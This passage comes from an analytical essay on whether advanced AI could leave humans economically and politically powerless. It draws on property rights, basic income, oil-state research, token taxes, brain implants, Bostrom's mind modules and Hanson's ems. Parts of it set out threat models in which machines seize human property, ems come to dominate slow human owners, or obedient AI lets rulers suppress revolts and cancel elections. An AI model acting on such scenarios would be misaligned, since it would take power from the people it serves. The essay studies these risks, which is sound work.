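Property also needs a state to enforce it. In Zvi's essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on property rights against superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Davidson points out that property depends on the state just as much today, but a worker who loses her savings now can still earn a wage. If nobody could earn a wage, anyone who lost their property might go hungry, as a pensioner who loses her pension may today.

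Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks that even very powerful machines would have reason to leave human property alone. The other 49 American states could easily defeat Alaska and take its wealth, roughly $1 trillion, and a constitutional amendment could make the seizure legal. Guive thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. Machines that owned property would face the same risk if they seized human property, since each would have to worry that its own could be taken next.

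The argument works only if there are many machines, none strong enough to win alone, and if they cannot coordinate well enough to do without property rights among themselves. Guive considers these conditions likely, and puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. He concedes that the British colonists who took Tasmania from its inhabitants probably lost nothing by it, and concludes that seizure is most likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a weak one. Zvi reads history less hopefully, and says that groups with wealth but little power have often lost their property while everyone else's stayed safe.

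Guive's remedy of letting machines own property also has a drawback. Owning property gives machines a reason to respect humans' property, which protects humans against theft, but it also lets machines save, which creates the conditions for humans' share of wealth to shrink.

Humans could also lose particular assets legally, to cleverer parties that use advertising, small print and lobbying. Mainly between 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed acts that enclosed common land in England, and many villagers who had lived partly off that land became landless labourers. Defenders of enclosure say it raised farm output and helped make later generations richer, but many of the villagers did not live to benefit. A good AI adviser would protect its client from small print, but not from a new law. Trammell and Patel expect people to get the best advice they can afford, so the poorest people would have the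 least protection.

### Basic income and shares for everyone

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two heads of AI companies on what to do for people without capital. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens ownership as well as income. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of a solution.

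A basic income could prevent poverty quite cheaply. If the American economy were twelve times as large, payments worth 5 per cent of output would match all of today's wages. Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources account for about 5 per cent of global income. If the American share were similar and stayed there, taxing all of it could fund the payments, and nobody could avoid the tax by moving land abroad. But the recipients would have no say in how the machines were used, and a later government could stop the payments. Zvi calls any such transfer charity once its recipients have no leverage.

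A capital endowment, meaning a stake in the economy for each person, would give people shareholders' votes as well as dividends. A government that wanted to take the stake back would have to confiscate property, which is harder than cancelling a payment. But people can sell or spend what they own, and in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limiting how fast people may spend.

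Equal endowments would not stay equal either, since families that saved more would pull steadily ahead. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend permanent, progressive taxes on capital, especially high rates on large inheritances, and perhaps a "baby bonus" for every newborn. They accept that this would slow growth.

The tax would also be hard for one country to enforce alone. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, at a 5 per cent return that country will have twice as much of his capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100 per cent return, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement. They warn that a tax haven might grow so fast that it could ignore other countries' sanctions.

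Spreading ownership would do more to prevent rule by a few rich humans than to prevent rule by machines. An owner with half of a company's shares has good reason to find out what its managers are doing and enough votes to replace them, but a citizen with one share in 300 million has neither. A national fund could vote on everyone's behalf, but its managers would then hold the power, and they might also leave the decisions to machines.

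## Whether governments would still answer to people they do not need

Property rights, taxes on capital and a basic income protect people only as long as governments uphold them. According to premise 4, governments will have less reason to do so once machines do the work, bring in the revenue and fight the wars.

The American sociologist and historian Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how rulers came to need their subjects. For centuries European states fought one another almost constantly, and their rulers had to get soldiers, money and supplies from the population. Taking these by force was expensive and provoked revolts, so rulers bargained. In exchange for taxes and service, subjects gained legal rights and assemblies whose consent the ruler needed before he could raise more. Charles I of England tried to avoid this bargain by governing without Parliament for eleven years from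 1629, relying on old royal dues and a levy for the navy. He had to summon Parliament again in 1640 because he could not pay for a war with Scotland. He might not have needed to if he had had a large income that did not depend on his subjects, such as oil revenue.

Military service later helped people win the vote in a similar way. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting for it in Vietnam.

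However, being useful may matter less once people can vote. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. The link between taxes and representation also looks weaker outside Europe. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts, but found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand accountable government.

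### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten whoever is in charge, by voting or by revolt. A government funded by income tax benefits from building schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If machines produced nearly all the income, schools would add little to tax revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have little financial reason to pay them.

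They compare such governments to rentier states, which live on resource income. They think AI will resemble oil more than the steam engine, because it takes vast amounts of capital, a few companies and states will control it, and it will earn them money without many workers. Countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse than others, a pattern called the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

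Resource income does not always have this effect. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler feared being overthrown. Oman's sultan faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state in response.

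Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a government with advanced AI. It could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and they know that the oil will run out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries. A state with capable machines would have neither constraint.

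The analogy with oil is weaker if AI turns out to be cheap and widely available. When several companies sell equally good systems, competition pushes the price down towards cost and customers get most of the benefit, which leaves little profit for companies to keep or governments to tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the corporate share rose towards those levels, it would show that a government depended less on its workers, though Norway's case suggests it would not show that the government had begun to neglect them.

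A government that ignored its citizens because its revenue came from machines would be an example of power concentration, unless its rulers had also handed their own decisions over to machines.

### What oil has done to dictatorships and democracies

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured each country's dependence on oil by its fuel exports as a share of national income, and controlled for other influences on democracy, such as Islam. Countries that depended more on oil were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross considered several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in government, which is the reverse of Tilly's bargain. It can also buy support with public spending, or pay for more police. And growth based on oil may not bring the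 social changes that usually promote democracy.

Haber and Menaldo objected that such comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country's early history might have made it both autocratic and dependent on oil, even if the oil did not cause the autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using records going back as far as 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

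In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign oil companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of these oil producers, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500 per person. This change is hard to see in two centuries of data because governments collected most of the oil money for only about the last 30 of those years.

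Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo for looking at resource-rich countries without a comparison group. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but by much less than other states, so oil may still have held them back.

The estimated effect is fairly small and depends on when the researchers assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Andersen and Ross suspect that nationalisation caused the change but say they cannot prove it.

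The evidence now favours the view that oil helps dictatorships survive. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a clear negative effect on democracy. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain this, because oil companies invest less in countries with bad governments, which should leave autocracies with less oil income. There are regional exceptions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning showed that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without.

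The AI argument depends more on what happens to countries that are already democracies, and the studies disagree about this. Some studies that Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. A few find that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but undermines weaker ones.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. It saves its oil income in a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, warns that other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government.

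Norway also still needs its people. About 70 per cent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians teach in the schools and serve in the army. Kuwait is closer to the case in premise 4. Its government gets most of its revenue from oil, yet its citizens elected a parliament that could block laws and question ministers. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He could do this partly because Kuwait had never been a full democracy, so even this case is weak evidence of what would happen to Norway if oil paid for everything.

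### How money, policy and opinion reinforce one another

The change around 1980 suggests that it matters whether governments or companies collect the money. If AI companies kept most of their profits and moved them to low-tax countries, governments would be short of money and might come to depend on the companies. They would not become independent of their citizens the way oil states did.

Kulveit and colleagues expect wealth, political power and culture to reinforce one another in that situation. Suppose that AI companies in a country with 200 million voters spend $500 million on lobbying and election campaigns, and win a tax break worth $5 billion a year. They get back ten times what they spent in the first year and can afford to spend more next time. The average voter loses $25 a year, probably too little to make a day of protest worthwhile. The companies could also use some of the money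 to persuade voters that the tax break creates jobs, which would make it harder for a later government to repeal.

This process has limits. A tax break that cost each voter $2,500 would be much harder to hide, and companies with opposing interests often lobby against each other. Companies also have influence because they employ voters. Automation removes that source of influence, since a politician who would fight to save a car factory has less reason to fight for a data centre with 50 staff. But a company that pays a large share of a country's taxes gains another source.

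AI companies are already spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 investors and executives in the industry, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The size of the fund shows that the industry expects political influence to be worth buying, but it doesn't measure how much influence the money gets.

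AI could affect public opinion more directly than earlier industries did, because people increasingly ask it for news and advice. A company that controls a popular system can influence how it answers questions about regulating AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about an unplanned change. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted very harmful ideas tended to lose out to others. If machines write, select and even read much of what circulates, ideas could spread without benefiting people, and voters could come to want things that reduce their own power.

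In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) also considers a future in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome, and thinks AI might instead create abundance with unprecedented freedom.

### Why voters might keep the power they have

The same kind of loop can preserve a good arrangement. Voters, judges and elected officials hold power now, before machines have made most people unnecessary, and they have good reason to keep it. Voters could tax AI companies and spend the money on schools, courts and independent broadcasters. Well-informed voters with fair courts would then be well placed to keep the tax. This loop would not depend on the government needing anyone's labour, because politicians would serve voters to win elections, as they already serve pensioners.

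Some of the oil research supports this objection. Ross cites Benjamin Smith, who suggested in 2004 that oil is better described as "pro-regime stability" than as anti-democratic, because it helps both dictatorships and democracies survive. The intelligence curse can be read in a similar way. In a working democracy, the existing powers include the electorate, and *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, predicts that AI will make existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

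Officials with the legal means can already restrain AI companies. OpenAI planned to free its business from the control of its non-profit parent, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The officials preserved the non-profit's formal control, but OpenAI still went ahead with removing the cap on investors' profits.

One problem with the objection is that officials may want to keep their own power without wanting voters to keep theirs. A president who expects to lose an election might prefer to cancel it. At present he would need thousands of people to cooperate, and some would refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed the president would not refuse, so elections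 protect people the economy doesn't need much better in a country whose soldiers and police are still human.

Voters may also fail to use their power. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that in 2024 freedom declined worldwide for the nineteenth year in a row, even though governments needed their citizens' work and taxes throughout. The decline weakens both the case for relying on voters and the claim that citizens are protected because governments need them.

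Drago and Laine argue that competition between states is a further difficulty, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that put everything into better machines. But rich democracies have paid for pensions and health care for decades without losing out to countries that spent less on them. The argument holds only if machines give states that spend less on their people an advantage that earlier technology did not.

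### Taxing AI while voters can still demand it

If citizens are going to lose their leverage, they have a reason to secure their position first. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) urge researchers to work out how governments could tax the use of AI, and want such laws in place before governments stop caring about their citizens.

They start from the loss of revenue from taxes on work. In a formula they take from Korinek and Lockwood, the largest share of national income that such taxes can raise is

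L / (1 + εL)

where L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the government taxes it. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of national income when the labour share is 60 per cent, but less than 5 per cent when the labour share is 5 per cent.

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge business customers by the token. Under the proposal, the government would add a percentage tax to that charge. At 10 per cent, a provider that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The customer's country would receive the money, so a provider could not escape the tax by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies of their own would get a share.

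Irwin and colleagues do not estimate how much the tax would raise, so the estimate here is a rough one. The American federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, more than $4 trillion of it from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If consumers spent $100 billion a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $10 billion, or 0.2 per cent of federal revenue. To replace the $4 trillion, they would have to spend $40 trillion, more than the whole American economy now produces. The tax could replace income tax only at a much higher rate or in a much larger economy.

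The tax would also not cover the use of AI that most concerns workers. It would apply only to final consumers, because taxing what businesses buy from one another can discourage investment. A student who used a chatbot for homework would therefore pay the tax, but a company that replaced its accountants with AI would not. An automation tax like the one that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose would fall on the company.

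Another weakness of a percentage tax on tokens is that it would raise less as prices fell. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a provider that did the same work with half the computation would pay half the computation tax, although the work was worth just as much. But if competition forced that provider to halve its prices, the percentage tax on tokens would also raise half as much. A fixed sum per token would avoid this problem, though governments would have to revise it as models changed.

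Companies could avoid the tax in several ways. The same text can be divided into tokens differently, so a provider could report a lower count. It could also hide the tokens that a model uses for reasoning before it answers, or claim to have used a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which run the computers for many AI providers, to check the counts in three stages:

1. **Outside checks.** The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
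2. **Standard rates.** If that fails, the provider pays according to the average use for that type of model. Norway does something similar with oil, which it taxes at an official price so that companies gain nothing by reporting a low one.
3. **Inside checks.** As a last resort, auditors examine how the model produced its answers.

Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now governments would need the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets. Some AI providers also own the cloud on which their models run, so they would be checking themselves. If a company runs a freely available model on its own computers, no seller or cloud company can report it. To find such companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

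Powerful countries could block the tax as well. When European countries taxed the sales of large digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

They want governments to legislate early, while citizens still have influence, but they also suggest collecting the tax only once AI profits have become enormous, so that it does not slow innovation. A government could pass the law now and set a level of profits at which the tax would start. But by the time profits reached that level, the companies would have far more money to spend on getting the law repealed.

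Even a successful token tax would help a government's budget more than it would help citizens influence the government. A government that took most of its revenue from AI would be a rentier state, with more reason to listen to a few companies than to millions of people who paid it nothing. It could put the money into a national fund, as Norway does with its oil money, but voters would still need the power to remove a government that raided the fund. Norwegian voters had that power decades before the country had any oil money.

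## Whether enhanced humans would keep up and leave the rest behind

Property and votes protect people without making them more capable, so both have to keep working against machines that can outthink owners and voters. Some technologists would rather enhance people's abilities to match the machines'. Premise 5 is that this fails, either because enhanced humans still fall behind the machines or because a few people pull ahead of everyone else.

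Enhancement means using technology to raise a healthy person's abilities. The simplest kind is a drug. Modafinil and Ritalin, which doctors prescribe for sleep disorders and attention deficits, can keep healthy people alert, but they don't necessarily make them more able. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers such drugs or a placebo before hard puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable load under a weight limit. People on the drugs worked longer and tried more combinations, but packed slightly less valuable loads.

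Genetic selection means testing several embryos and choosing the one whose genes best predict a trait. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos for intelligence would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictions would increase the gain, but the child would still take two decades to grow up.

A brain implant uses electrodes to record signals from the brain or send signals to it. Uploading, the most extreme enhancement, would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of the mind on a computer, which nobody can do yet. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how a brain behaves.

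### The proposal to merge

Ray Kurzweil thinks people will stay relevant by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected that microscopic robots in the brain would link people's thoughts to computers in the 2030s, and that the non-biological part of human intelligence would eventually far exceed the biological part. He regards such people as still human, so in his view humans and machines would not be competing.

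Elon Musk's reason is more defensive. He has said that even a benign superintelligence might leave people in the position of house cats. In 2016 he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk believes humans and machines will become one. Musk argued in 2017 that the main obstacle is bandwidth, the speed at which a brain and a computer can exchange information, particularly the brain's output. The investment firm Social Capital makes the same argument, saying that the brain takes in about a billion bits of information a second but can express only about 10.

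The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they calculate that people type, talk and play video games at roughly 10 bits a second, and argue that the brain itself sets this limit, since it follows one line of thought at a time. If they are right, a faster connection would help a healthy person very little, and Musk could communicate with his computer just as well by telephone.

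### What implants could do by late 2026

Everyone who has received a Neuralink implant so far has done so for a medical reason, usually paralysis. The company had more than 30 participants in November 2026, when American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, which causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible, and that the implant remains experimental.

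China went further in March, when its regulator approved NEO, an implant made by Neuracle, for ordinary clinical use. According to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, this was the first such approval for an invasive system. Eight electrodes detect when the patient tries to imagine moving a hand, and a computer uses the signal to operate a soft robotic glove. All 32 people who had received NEO by then could grip objects they could not grip before, according to Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026). By November about 120 people in China had some kind of brain-computer implant, but doctors had written only 12 commercial prescriptions for NEO, according to the trade site 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* puts the number of recipients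 worldwide in the hundreds.

Most of the speed measurements come from Neuralink, whose figures appear in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* and Kazinform's *Парализованных людей научили управлять роботами и рисовать силой мысли*. *Neuralink statistics*, on the fan site ElonX, lists personal records for six participants. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a separate typing implant that university researchers tested.

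| Task | Speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8–10 bits a second | Tesla Mag |
| Six Neuralink participants moving a cursor | 4.9–10.4 bits a second | ElonX |
| Neuralink participants typing with imagined fingers | Up to 40 words a minute | Tesla Mag |
| University typing implant, faster of two participants | 22 words a minute, 1.6 per cent of words wrong | Brown University |
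| Neuralink's target for restoring speech | About 140 words a minute | Kazinform |

These results can transform the life of someone who could not use a computer before, but they give a healthy person no reason to have brain surgery, because the best participants have only just matched an ordinary computer mouse. The results also fit Zheng and Meister's view, though a cursor task cannot show whether some other connection would do better. In *Think Fast*, the implant maker Paradromics claims more than 200 bits a second on a benchmark it designed, but that figure measures how much information the device can carry, which may be far more than a person can deliberately produce.

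The number of implants is also growing slowly. According to ElonX, Neuralink once told investors that it would have implanted 38 people by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026, but it had reached only 19 by the end of 2025. In *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, a competitor told The Debrief that "high volume" realistically means hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands and perhaps eventually tens of thousands. At 50,000 a year, reaching 1 per cent of Americans would take 68 years.

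Language models have improved much faster than brain implants. Better algorithms alone produced a 22,000-fold gain in nine years, while Neuralink's first participant reached 9.5 bits a second and the best of those who followed him reached 10.4. The two measures are not equivalent, but models are easier to upgrade. A developer can replace every copy of a model in a day, while a person with last year's implant may need another operation.

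AI could speed up the development of brain implants. It already helps to decode brain signals, and superhuman machines might solve problems in neuroscience that people haven't been able to solve. But those machines would already be ahead of people when the implants arrived, and people would have to trust the machines to design them.

### How an advantage becomes a requirement

If an implant did make healthy people more capable, the rest could fall behind without anyone intending to exclude them. Suppose one accountant gets an implant that lets her do 20 per cent more work in a day. She wins clients from her rivals, so they get implants to win them back. Once most accountants have implants, firms set deadlines that the others can't meet and stop interviewing them. An accountant who refuses surgery or can't pay for it can no longer get hired, even though she is as good at her job as before.

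Literacy went through similar stages. Being unable to read did a medieval farmer little harm, but today it shuts an adult out of most good jobs. Governments eventually taught nearly everyone to read, though, so the process need not end with a permanent underclass.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that governments would provide enhancement to everyone. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he argues that twentieth-century states gave the masses schools and hospitals because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. If algorithms and drones replaced those people, elites would no longer have that reason, and a "useless class" of unemployable people would emerge. Medicine would also shift from healing people to upgrading them. Healing brings people up to a common standard that everyone can in principle reach. Upgrading gives some people an edge over others and has no natural stopping point,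 so economic inequality could become biological.

Harari's argument has the same weakness as the intelligence curse, since rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners who neither work nor fight. Also, if machines make ordinary people unnecessary by being better at everything, they could make slightly improved people unnecessary too. Harari's upgraded elite would then have to live off its property or its power, neither of which requires upgrades.

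### Whether the unenhanced would still count as equals

Some philosophers fear that enhanced people would have a higher moral status, so that their interests would rightly count for more. Allen Buchanan rejects this in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). In his view, people have equal status because they all pass the same threshold, which is being able to understand and act on reasons and be held to account for what they do. A brilliant physicist is further above this threshold than her neighbour but has no greater right to life, and an implant that made her even more brilliant would not change that.

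Nicholas Agar replied in a 2013 paper that there may be another threshold of status above the human one. A sheep cannot grasp why a person has higher status than it does, so the fact that people cannot imagine a status above their own is weak evidence that none exists. Many people think it acceptable to experiment on animals to save human lives. Beings of higher status might justify sacrificing humans in the same way, so Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create them.

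In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar also argues that people should not want to become such beings. He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what humans can currently achieve. In his view, much of what people value, such as their relationships and achievements, is valuable partly because of the kind of creature they are, and a radically enhanced person might no longer care about any of it. Uploading also carries a risk of death. If the philosopher John Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, a person who uploads and discards her body has killed herself. Agar thinks that someone who could live well without uploading should not take that risk.

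Buchanan's threshold gives enhanced people a reason to treat others as equals, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, or that unenhanced people could take part in society. He has compared designing an economy to choosing a card game for a family. If the adults choose bridge, a small child can't play, even though the child's abilities haven't changed. Daniel Wikler, another philosopher, applies a similar idea to civil rights. The law already stops ten-year-olds from signing most contracts because they may not understand them. If an enhanced majority wrote contracts, tax forms and ballot papers that no ordinary adult could follow, it could use the same reasoning to appoint guardians for ordinary adults, who could then lose control of their own affairs while keeping equal moral status.

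### Assistants, falling costs and legal protection

AI assistants may remove the advantage that implants would give. An accountant with a phone can consult the same system as a rival with an implant, without surgery and often for free. The implant would then matter only in work where seconds count, such as flying a fighter plane. This is a strong objection to the idea that implants will divide humanity, at least while connecting a brain directly to a machine adds so little. It is less reassuring about the machines themselves, because if the assistant supplies most of the skill, an employer may eventually decide it doesn't need the accountant.

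Access could also spread as costs fall. Reading one person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. The price of surgery is unlikely to fall like that, because surgeons' time does not get cheaper the way chips do. American regulators approved the first cochlear implant, which restores some hearing, in 1984, but the number of devices implanted worldwide did not pass a million until about 2022.

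Buchanan argues in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that governments would have good reason to speed up the spread of enhancements, as they did with literacy and vaccines, because productive citizens benefit one another. That reason disappears if machines do nearly all the work, although voters could still demand access for its own sake. Even a fairly short delay might matter if each generation of implants made it easier to afford the next, since late buyers would stay behind.

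The law can protect people who refuse enhancement. Since 2006, Wisconsin has prohibited requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted, and a 2008 federal law stops American employers from using genetic information in hiring. Legislatures could extend such rules to brain implants and guarantee that unenhanced people keep equal voting rights and access to courts. Their income is harder to protect. An employer who pays by results would still pay more to an accountant whose implant made her more productive, and a country that banned implants at work might lose business to one that didn't.

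### Why competition might drop the biological part

In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that was also open to grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were better at working with the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little and slows them down. A mind that is part human and part machine could have the same problem, because its machine part would get faster every year while its biological part would not. If speed wins contracts, competition favours minds that rely less and less on their biological part.

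The philosopher Nick Bostrom follows this reasoning to its conclusion in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines that uploading becomes possible and that engineers learn to separate a mind into modules for arithmetic, language and so on. An upload that needs its accounts done can then rent a first-class arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own. It might then rent a language module, and finally an executive module that examines its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves would be like people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient, and the others would outcompete them over time.

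Bostrom describes two bad outcomes. In one, the most efficient arrangements of modules are not conscious, so a rich and technically brilliant civilisation contains nobody who benefits from it. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only monotonous work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone to compete. He fears a future without conscious minds that enjoy their lives, and he sees no fundamental moral difference between minds made of neurons and minds made of silicon.

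Minds that kept their consciousness and their hobbies might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number but hold an ever-smaller share of the world's wealth. Kulveit and colleagues later called the second outcome relative disempowerment. Bostrom counts it as a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Bostrom does not claim that any of this will happen. A mind roughly like a human one might turn out to be the most efficient combination of mental modules, if modules work well only with others built to fit them. Play and art might also survive as ways to show off ability. Bostrom doubts this second possibility, because auditors could check a digital mind's abilities by inspecting it directly, just as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging customers by their watches.

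Bostrom's remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that live worthwhile lives, which would be less wasteful than a ban. But a country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals. He therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so the remedy could itself bring humans under a machine's control.

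The outsourcing part of the argument does not depend on uploading. People already hand over arithmetic, writing and some personal decisions to machines. But someone with a body can't delete the parts of her brain she no longer uses, and she needs food and a home whether or not she does any thinking. The danger for her is that employers replace her altogether.

### How copying drives down wages

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what an economy of uploads might look like in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls them ems, short for brain emulations, and assumes that they arrive before any other cheap AI of human ability. Their wages fall because a firm can copy a trained worker. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that wages stop falling when they just cover the computer hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever it takes to attract a productive em to the job.

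Suppose the hardware for one em costs $2,000 a year. Training an em lawyer costs $500,000, but the firm makes 1,000 copies for a year's work, so training costs $500 per copy. Attracting the lawyer adds another $500 per copy. As long as em lawyers earn more than $3,000 a year, someone can profit by making more of them, and the extra copies push the wage down to $3,000. A human lawyer who needs $20,000 a year for food and rent can't live on that.

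The em in this example earns 50 per cent more than she costs to run. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) reads Hanson as hinting at a margin of about that size, and points out that it matters a good deal whether the true figure is 50 per cent or 1 per cent.

Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that population growth would keep wages near subsistence. He was wrong about the next two centuries, partly because people have few children and take years to raise them. Ems have neither limit, and a thousand ems that doubled in number every week would outnumber living humans in less than six months. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the em economy to double at least once a month. If it doubled in four weeks while the number of ems doubled weekly, there would be sixteen times as many ems and only twice as much output, so the average em's income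 would fall to an eighth of what it was. Bostrom likewise argues that a government that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon be bankrupt.

Ordinary humans have a much easier life in Hanson's account. They all have to retire, but he says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. According to TED, most live comfortably on their investments, far from the crowded cities where the ems work. If returns kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. Someone who started with nothing to invest would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

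Hanson writes that robots would dominate the world and sideline ordinary humans. His colleague Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that this describes a great life for humans, whom the ems would "dominate" no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. The comparison is fair about the humans' income, but it assumes that shareholders can still supervise their workers. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human. If a human owner took a day to answer a question, her em manager would wait what felt like nearly three years, and elections held every four years would feel 4,000 years apart to the ems who had to obey the winners. Hanson says only that the ems leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while".

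It is unclear whether this would be rule by machines or by people. Most of Hanson's ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive humans. If a copy is still the person it came from, those few hundred people would hold more power than any elite in history. But the copies would hold that power, while the originals, who would think no faster than other humans, would have to retire too.

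## Whether machines that obey their makers would prevent the outcome

Hanson's ems have their own wishes because they are copies of people. Most AI developers are trying to build machines that pursue only the goals people give them. If the developers succeeded, the owner of the hammer factory could hand over every decision and still get what he wanted. Many AI safety researchers therefore doubt that economic competition alone could put machines in charge.

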